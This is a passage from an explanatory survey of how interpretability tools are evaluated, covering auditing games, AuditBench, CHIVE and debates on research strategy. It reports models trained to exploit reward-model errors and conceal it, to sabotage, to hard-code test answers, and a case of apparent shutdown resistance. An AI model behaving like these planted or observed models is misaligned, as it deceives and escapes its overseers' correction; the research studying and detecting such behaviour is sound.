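Méloux and colleagues point out that the test can take little compute, because it doesn't require retraining the model and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But that is enough for only one test. An investigator who tries 12 layers and applies a strict correction, dividing the threshold by 12, would need at least 239 random networks. Someone who tests 10,000 features at a threshold of 0.05 without any correction should expect about 500 false positives, which is the salmon problem. Testing SAEs takes more compute still, because each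 random network needs its own SAE.

Méloux and colleagues intend these rules for results presented as findings, not for exploratory work. An investigator can still use a natural language autoencoder to get ideas about what to test, even though its explanations contain false details.

### What intervention adds

Results from random networks do not refute findings that researchers have checked by intervention. A pattern carried over from the input may not affect the model's answers, but steering with the toxic persona feature changed them. A description score could not have shown that effect.

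Interventions on chosen features or attention heads also need to be compared with interventions on random ones. The studies of emergent misalignment and of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included this comparison, and the random interventions had weaker effects.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the effect of changing a component is well defined and measurable. But this effect does not show that the component is the only place where the behaviour arises, because other components may be able to do the same job. Researchers have also removed apparently important components and seen no change in behaviour because other parts of the network compensated.

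Intervention is less able to rule out false explanations when researchers search through many ways of matching an algorithm to a network. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations even for random networks. A direction that researchers choose beforehand and compare with random ones is better evidence than the best match from a flexible search. These doubts apply more strongly to the attribution graph for Claude's answer of 491, because the published accounts include no intervention that tests it.

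### A proposal for continuous review

Better statistics in individual papers would not settle disagreements between papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a type of mathematical task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

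In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a study after publication. It would collect replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, which are now scattered across forums, chat servers and social media. For example, one researcher retested a well-known circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment on a blog post. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks or repeating an SAE result with several random seeds. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and alert readers if any of them turned out to be wrong.

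Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. In the study, researchers copy activations from one run into another and count a component as important if this makes the label "urgent" more probable. Auditors reproduce the results but find the measure misleading. Suppose the probability of "urgent" rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while that of "not urgent" rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The model still favours "not urgent" by two to one, so the component has not changed the model's preference between the two labels. Measuring the difference between the labels' scores, as the guidelines recommend, would show this.

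The platform would need many active reviewers, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge they have not recruited them yet. Researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work, so the proposal includes public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions. The platform would also need ways to verify experts, filter out spam and decide who sets the guidelines.

One objection is that the field is too young for standards and that imposing them could discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that waiting would leave a larger and more disorganised literature to sort out. They also warn that passing a checklist does not prove a study is right.

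Access is a harder problem for the largest models. Reviewers can rerun experiments on open models such as Pythia, but they cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude's internals without access to its weights. A public platform could collect criticism of those studies and requests for further tests, but Anthropic would have to run the tests itself or give outsiders access to the model.

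## Whether the tools help an investigator

An accurate explanation may add nothing to what an investigator already knows. Researchers therefore measure a tool's *uplift*, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it. Interpretability tools have often given some uplift when somebody had deliberately trained an odd behaviour into a model. But in August 2026, a large study of behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained in found no uplift from three of the same kinds of tool.

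### A model trained to please its graders

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and investigators try to find out what the group did. The game has a known right answer, which real audits lack. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 and describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, sometimes give the wrong scores, and the researchers made up 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and mark answers down for suggesting a visit to the doctor. The researchers trained the model on invented articles, memos and abstracts that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study, and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.

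The other five errors tested whether the model had learned more than a list of habits. It exploited these too, although training had never rewarded it for that. It also picked up new errors from its prompt. After reading a news article saying that reward models rate code blocks highly, it sometimes put a needless code block in its answer to an unrelated question. Versions not trained on the invented documents did these things substantially less. The odd behaviours therefore had a single root cause: the model did whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it to hide this when questioned.

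### What the four teams found

Three teams received the model's weights and training data, in which one in 10,000 pretraining documents was invented. The fourth team could only send the model prompts.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | SAEs and forced openings | 31 |
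| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Forced openings and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | over 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One was for biases in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most were the invented documents.

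Team 3 used forced openings, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. After an opening such as "I should remember not to mention", some continuations referred to reward models or an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when a coincidence involving a fictional person's name led it to the documents that search would have found.

Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours but identified fewer than 15% of them and never found the cause. Without the training data, it could not rule out that someone had trained each behaviour separately.

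The fastest team used SAEs, but this is weak evidence that SAEs help. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, which the organisers split only after they knew that one member had found the answer in 90 minutes. That time is therefore the best result from a larger group.

Marks and colleagues also found that a much simpler method would have worked. They used a small, unrelated language model to search for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search did not use the model under investigation, so the SAE may also have been finding texts about AI behaviour rather than revealing something hidden in the model.

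SAEs had an advantage when the researchers started from examples of the behaviour, such as a recipe containing chocolate. Searching for similar texts usually failed with these examples, because a recipe doesn't resemble an article about reward models. The feature for reward-model biases was active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. However, the researchers made these comparisons after the game, when they knew what to look for.

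### Replacing the teams with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, which lets researchers compare tools over many runs. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved one such game in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

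Both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were important to these wins. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. This again suggests that the SAE had mainly helped the agents find the right documents.

They therefore set a harder test for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They trained an NLA and an SAE without the invented documents and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the NLA, the agents could succeed even without access to the target model's training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found text describing the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help in any version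 of the test. Their features represented individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

It is less clear where the NLA got this information. The researchers made the NLA from the target model, which had trained on the invented documents, so its text may come partly from what it had learned about reward models rather than from the activation it was describing. The researchers think that training the NLA drew out knowledge the target already had. An auditor can use the text as a lead either way, but it is weaker evidence of what the model represented while writing the recipe.

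The benefit also depended on which training data the agents could search. NLAs helped agents that could search all of it. These agents mostly searched the later stages of training, which did not contain the invented documents. Agents that could search only the pretraining data quickly found the documents by themselves, so the NLA added nothing, and they did better than the agents with all the data. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer of the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the cause.

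Outsiders can now run similar tests on a replica of the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, but these tests still cover only one model with one hidden objective.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training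 material and method of preventing confession.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
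| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them all, and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the three techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

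The interpretability tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, five tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gain was less than one percentage point. With the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average when it used the tools.

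These averages include some large successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that had a helper model. For the model that favoured people from Anthropic, none of the interpretability tools helped, but having the target write user messages did. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated staff from different companies.

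The tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the investigating agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. SAEs found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same features.

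Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. The scoring doesn't count the nine wrong guesses that can accompany a right one, so it gives little indication of how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the test was small, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

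### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

Auditors might find one model's quirk more easily than another's simply because the model shows it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training until nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often.

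The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools revealed the quirk. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to find across different quirks, tools and models. Retraining with the data in a different order barely changed the results, so the gaps between methods were not just luck, although the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

One method was meant to be more realistic. The researchers worked the quirk into data that the model's developers had used to teach it which answers people prefer, rather than adding a separate round of training at the end. Activation oracles and steering usually revealed less about these versions than about the others. This matters for the auditing games because their planted behaviour usually comes from a concentrated extra round of training.

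The researchers then had each model write ordinary answers and trained a different model on them. Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 16.3% of the time in the newly trained models, compared with 41.1% in the original ones. One possible reason is that the original training texts were unnatural in style and left traces that the tools could detect. The second model never saw those texts and learned the quirk from the first model's ordinary answers.

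Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably hide a quirk. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Szablewski and colleagues also note that their best results generally came from comparing a model with its version from before the quirk. Someone investigating a new commercial model often has no such version.

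These were tiny models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to large models that deceive people. But if a tool's success can depend this much on how a behaviour got into the model, high scores on planted behaviours don't reliably predict how well the tool will work on behaviours that arise by themselves.

### A wrong answer about random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that nobody had planted. Using a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), they sampled replies, screened them for anything unexpected, investigated the cause, and verified the result.

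For the first step, they ran a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In one of them, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min and computes

$$\lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it lies between 2 and 9.

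In the screening step, Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies, flagged this mistake as unexpected, and wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising it. A separate model used that same question to judge every later reply, so the error rates could be compared. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of the 30 original replies.

An agent then investigated by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new replies for each edit. When it renamed max and min to a and b without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Names such as upper and lower brought the mistake back, while names such as multiplier and offset mostly prevented it. Gemma had apparently relied on the meanings of the names instead of following the arithmetic.

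Finally, a judge model checked whether the edits had isolated this cause, and the researchers kept only well-supported investigations. The whole process cost about $2 per behaviour, not counting running Gemma.

This explains the mistake in terms of the prompt, but not in terms of Gemma's internal computation or its training data.

### Predicting the result of an edit

The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They judged each explanation by its *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. If Gemma's error came from the parameter names, a good explanation should help an investigator predict that renaming the parameters will prevent the error.

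The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out experiments with results in between. Renaming the parameters cut the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit counted as true.

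The gap between 15 and 50 is there because 30 replies give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour has true rates $p_1$ before the edit and $p_2$ after it, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{30} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{30}}$$

This is about 13 points when both rates are 50%. An edit that does nothing could therefore easily seem to change the rate by 15 points, but would almost never seem to change it by 50 points. However, the test misses causes of moderate strength.

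Another model, the predictor, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either without tools or with up to five uses of one interpretability tool. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if a predictor gives two true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly and scores 0.75.

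These were the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and NLAs and SAEs made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller target model. Varying how often Opus 4.8 could use the tools and how many tokens it could examine did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions.

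### What the tools told the predictor

The tools did change the predictor's predictions, but in both directions. In one conversation, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The predictor had to say whether Gemma would still recommend it if the user stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. It was undecided until it read the NLA's text, which contained nothing about the difference between programs that can write and those that can't. It then correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

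In another conversation, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, and it stopped choosing "xqc" when the agent changed that setting. But xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's text was about famous streamers. Given this text, the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

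The NLA's text rarely contained the information the predictor needed. It included an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Running the NLA on every token raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the low rate was not due to the predictor reading the wrong tokens.

Vaguer hints were more common. The NLA's text contained at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so hints carried some information. But the predictor could already get almost all of it from the conversation, and adding the hints to its prediction improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

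All three tools also tended to bias the predictor towards expecting no effect. This may be because their outputs usually didn't mention a causal link, and the predictor took that as a sign that there was none. With the NLA, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Planted behaviours seem easier to identify from a tool's output. In an auditing game, the secret is often something that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a reward model in a recipe, so an investigator can look for whatever appears in the output but not in the prompt. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was in the prompt. A tool that outputs "parameter names" and "range of a function" has only repeated the conversation, and the investigator still has to work out whether one caused the other. The results on training methods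 support this, because quirks with a less artificial origin were often harder to find.

The two tests also set different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model, whereas CHIVE gives the investigator a behaviour and a possible cause, and the task is to judge whether that cause is real. Supporters of NLAs recommend them mainly for suggesting causes, and a tool could do that well but still fail CHIVE's test.

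However, Karvonen and colleagues doubt that investigators need much help thinking of possible causes. They took four cases in which NLAs had apparently revealed a cause, described them to two older Claude models, and asked each model for its five best guesses. In the case where Claude Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's wrong result, both models put the accepted cause first in all ten attempts. For the replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three, and had it among its first three guesses in six. Neither model could have read about the cases, which were published after their training.

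This weakens the claim that an NLA was needed to think of these causes. But people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, and may have included only the details that mattered. An investigator with a list of five guesses also still has to find out which is right. In the language case, the NLA's repeated mentions of Russian gave the researchers a reason to take one explanation seriously before they searched the training data.

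CHIVE also limited the tools to reading activations. It ruled out steering and patching because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. This restriction makes the test fair but unlike a real investigation, where people read activations, form a hypothesis and then intervene. CHIVE also did not test attribution graphs, which might be better at revealing causal links.

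The conversation also contained much of the evidence. Predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.8 from reading it alone, which left less for a tool to add. There was still room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. The researchers also chose behaviours with clear causes that they could test by editing the prompt, so that the answers could be checked. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where such checks are impossible, for example in deciding whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The tools might still help there, but the study removes one reason for trusting them, because they gave no uplift on similar questions with known answers.

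Training a model on the results of CHIVE's experiments worked better than giving a predictor interpretability tools. After training on about 37,000 claims about itself, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted the effects of new edits almost as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. A version of Llama trained on the same claims about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen's success isn't evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

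### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Sometimes an investigator can settle an alarming case by changing the prompt. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a warning that their computer would shut down before they had finished.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems, which it treated as its main task. The researchers then added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, and the resistance disappeared. The same change worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

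The team did not need to look at any activations. If the models had put their own survival above their instructions, a clearer instruction should not have been enough to make them comply. The experiment covers only this scenario, and a model might also comply because it suspected a test. But conflicting instructions explain what the models did here, and an investigator can check that explanation by editing a few prompts.

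## How progress in interpretability is judged

The Google DeepMind team that explained the shutdown case by editing prompts had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It judged progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that it would have progressed much faster with a different measure. Researchers disagree about what that measure should be, partly because they want different things from interpretability.

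### A detector for harmful requests

The team had adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping to get a readable version of any activation. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how much this mattered. An error of zero would mean that the features captured everything, which seemed unrealistic. If a new design cut the error from, say, 30% to 25%, the team could not name anything new that researchers could do as a result.

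The team learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The simple method, and therefore the baseline, was a linear probe. To build one, researchers record the model's activation $x$ on harmful and harmless requests and fit a weight for every number in it:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

The probe flags a request if $s$ is above zero. A sparse SAE probe computes the same kind of sum from the strengths $z_i$ of a small set $K$ of features:

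$$s = \sum_{i \in K} v_i z_i + c$$

A person can look up the labels of these few features, whereas the thousands of weights in a linear probe have no labels. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe might learn a coincidence in the training set, such as its harmful requests being short. A detector made from a few meaningful features should be less likely to do that.

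This prediction was mostly false. SAEs did worse than the simple baseline on harmful intent, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) also notes. They also did poorly at unlearning (removing a piece of knowledge from a model). In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority.

One possible reason is that SAE features are too specific. Suppose the training requests are about poisons and hacking, and the SAE has a separate feature for each. A sparse probe would pick those two features and miss a request for help with blackmail, whereas a linear probe might find a direction that all harmful requests share. The SAE also loses part of the activation, and that part may have contained useful information.

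The test favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. The team still thinks SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown names. It advises anyone with a clear target to collect examples of it rather than use an SAE. The work on emergent misalignment fits this advice, because an SAE suggested the link with sarcasm, but subtracting two averages was enough to control the behaviour.

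### Choosing the task first

The December 2025 post generalises from this experience. The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. The post advises researchers to choose a problem that stands in the way, which it calls a North Star. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they then need a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress on the real problem.

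The team's main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better, despite the work that had gone into SAEs. The researchers also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, and the team concludes that partial understanding can be enough.

The post treats the 8% misbehaviour after steering as misalignment that the tests had missed, but steering may have caused some of it. When the team discusses how to turn this problem into a proxy task, it acknowledges that ruling out side effects is the main difficulty.

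The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first (prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering) and developing a new method only when these have failed. In the shutdown case, reading the reasoning and editing the prompt were enough. The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

A proxy task can test understanding without being a benchmark. Auditing games test it by having investigators find out what is wrong with a model. Another example is a project the team supervised on what models learn from being trained to reason. The researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that the two mostly agreed. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers gave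 the base model the word "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering too.

This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Someone who doubted every interpretability concept could still accept this as evidence, which is what the team wants from a proxy task.

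A well-known weakness of proxy tasks is that people can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, uses objective tasks differently. According to the post, Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful for guiding the research. In the Sonnet experiment, for example, many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. If the researchers had searched for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, they would probably have found some, but they would have learned little about how Sonnet behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

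### What a metric can displace

In 2026, the blogger yogesh objected in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers who follow DeepMind's advice will neglect understanding. A method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone how the model works, and a real discovery about a model may not improve any metric. Researchers could track both, but yogesh expects them to favour the metric because it is easier to see. Interpretability research also takes extra work because it deals with a model's internals, yet it has to compete with methods that don't, so the projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods.

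CHIVE partly supports this worry. Training a model on the results of earlier prompt edits was the most successful way to predict the effects of new ones, but researchers learn nothing about the computation from it. yogesh's own example, natural language autoencoders (NLAs), is less convincing. yogesh argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be made up. Both complaints are true, but an NLA also helped Anthropic find the faulty training data behind the replies in the wrong language, which was a discovery about a model that a developer could act on.

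A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research around its expected impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that considering only projects that might have an impact within ten years would rule out work like theirs. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

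Part of this disagreement is about time. DeepMind's team thinks it plausible that AGI is two to five years away, and it especially values work that would be useful by then. But it says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research that is never checked tends to make no progress. This second claim is more controversial, and a handful of successful projects cannot settle it.

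### Small models, understood completely

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, because each experiment gives only a little information and the resulting picture can be misleading. Full understanding would work more like a proper debugger, which shows the programmer all at once which assumptions were wrong. It would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be either well behaved or only pretending to be.

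The author also argues that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Methods that only happen to work on current models are likely to fail at some point, and a detailed understanding might at least give developers some warning.

The essay agrees with DeepMind that a field needs good feedback, but proposes to get it by measuring the explanations themselves. One measure is whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a normalised version of this *faithfulness*:

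$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance on the task. $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated.

A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Let $m$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this difference is 4.0 for the full network, 3.4 for the circuit alone and 1.0 with everything ablated. The faithfulness is then

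$$f = \frac{3.4 - 1.0}{4.0 - 1.0} = 0.8$$

Without the normalisation, the circuit would seem to account for 85% of the behaviour, because that figure would include a preference that remains when no circuit is present.

A circuit can get a perfect score and still be a bad explanation. Suppose the circuit gives 7.0 on half of the prompts and 1.0 on the other half, while the full network gives 4.0 on all of them. The circuit's average is 4.0, so $f$ is exactly 1. But the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network on half of the prompts, and it overshoots the full network on the rest.

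The score also depends on how researchers ablate a component. They often replace its output with an average. If they average over similar test sentences, the result still contains whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that two people are present, so the circuit does not have to compute it. Averaging over ordinary training text removes this information, which makes the test harder.

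In 2022, researchers studying this task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. They did not try to explain the feed-forward blocks. The OpenAI team has since trained small models with most of the connections between components missing. It reports that half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models, under the harder kind of ablation. People can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

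These results show that very simple circuits can exist, but the author acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the team built new models to be easy to understand. Even in these models, neurons and connections picked at random are usually much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the author can think of. The plan is to improve on such tests until researchers have an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and then to apply what they learn to larger models.

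One reader of the essay replied that no person could ever fully understand a large model, because models contain too much detail about the world. The reader added that looking up only the details relevant to a question would not solve the problem, since something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer. Researchers might settle for answers that are more reliable than those of other methods, but the reader saw little difference between this and pragmatic interpretability.

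Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simple signals become less reliable with use. If developers use a lie detector to decide how to train a model, the training may favour models whose lies the detector misses. A deeper understanding might stay reliable for longer under such training, and would give developers a better chance of fixing the cause of the lying. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on the ambitious approach, although nobody has yet shown that deeper understanding has these advantages in a large model.

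### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the ambitious goal makes sense. In his May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he points out that a modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Any short explanation must therefore omit things, and it will tend to omit unusual cases, where surprises and risks often arise.

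He supports this with a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers identified components that seemed to perform a particular task, but these did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

The size argument works well against a short explanation of a whole model, but less well against a short explanation of one behaviour, since most of the terabytes may have nothing to do with that behaviour. For example, one sentence is enough to say that Gemma's mistake about random numbers came from two parameter names. But that sentence does not explain how Gemma handles other names in other programs, so Hendrycks's point about unusual cases still applies.

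Hendrycks still wants researchers to look inside models. He recommends studying patterns across many neurons without trying to work out the underlying mechanism, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than individual molecules. Persona vectors are one example. In practice, his advice is quite close to DeepMind's, although he expects less from research on circuits.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

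In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's long essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the hope that large models might be interpretable. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things.

The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He blames the model's many confusing last-layer neurons on design problems and weak tools. When he retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

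Cammarata describes a process in language models that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Each neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable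 has changed too. Cammarata says his estimate depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

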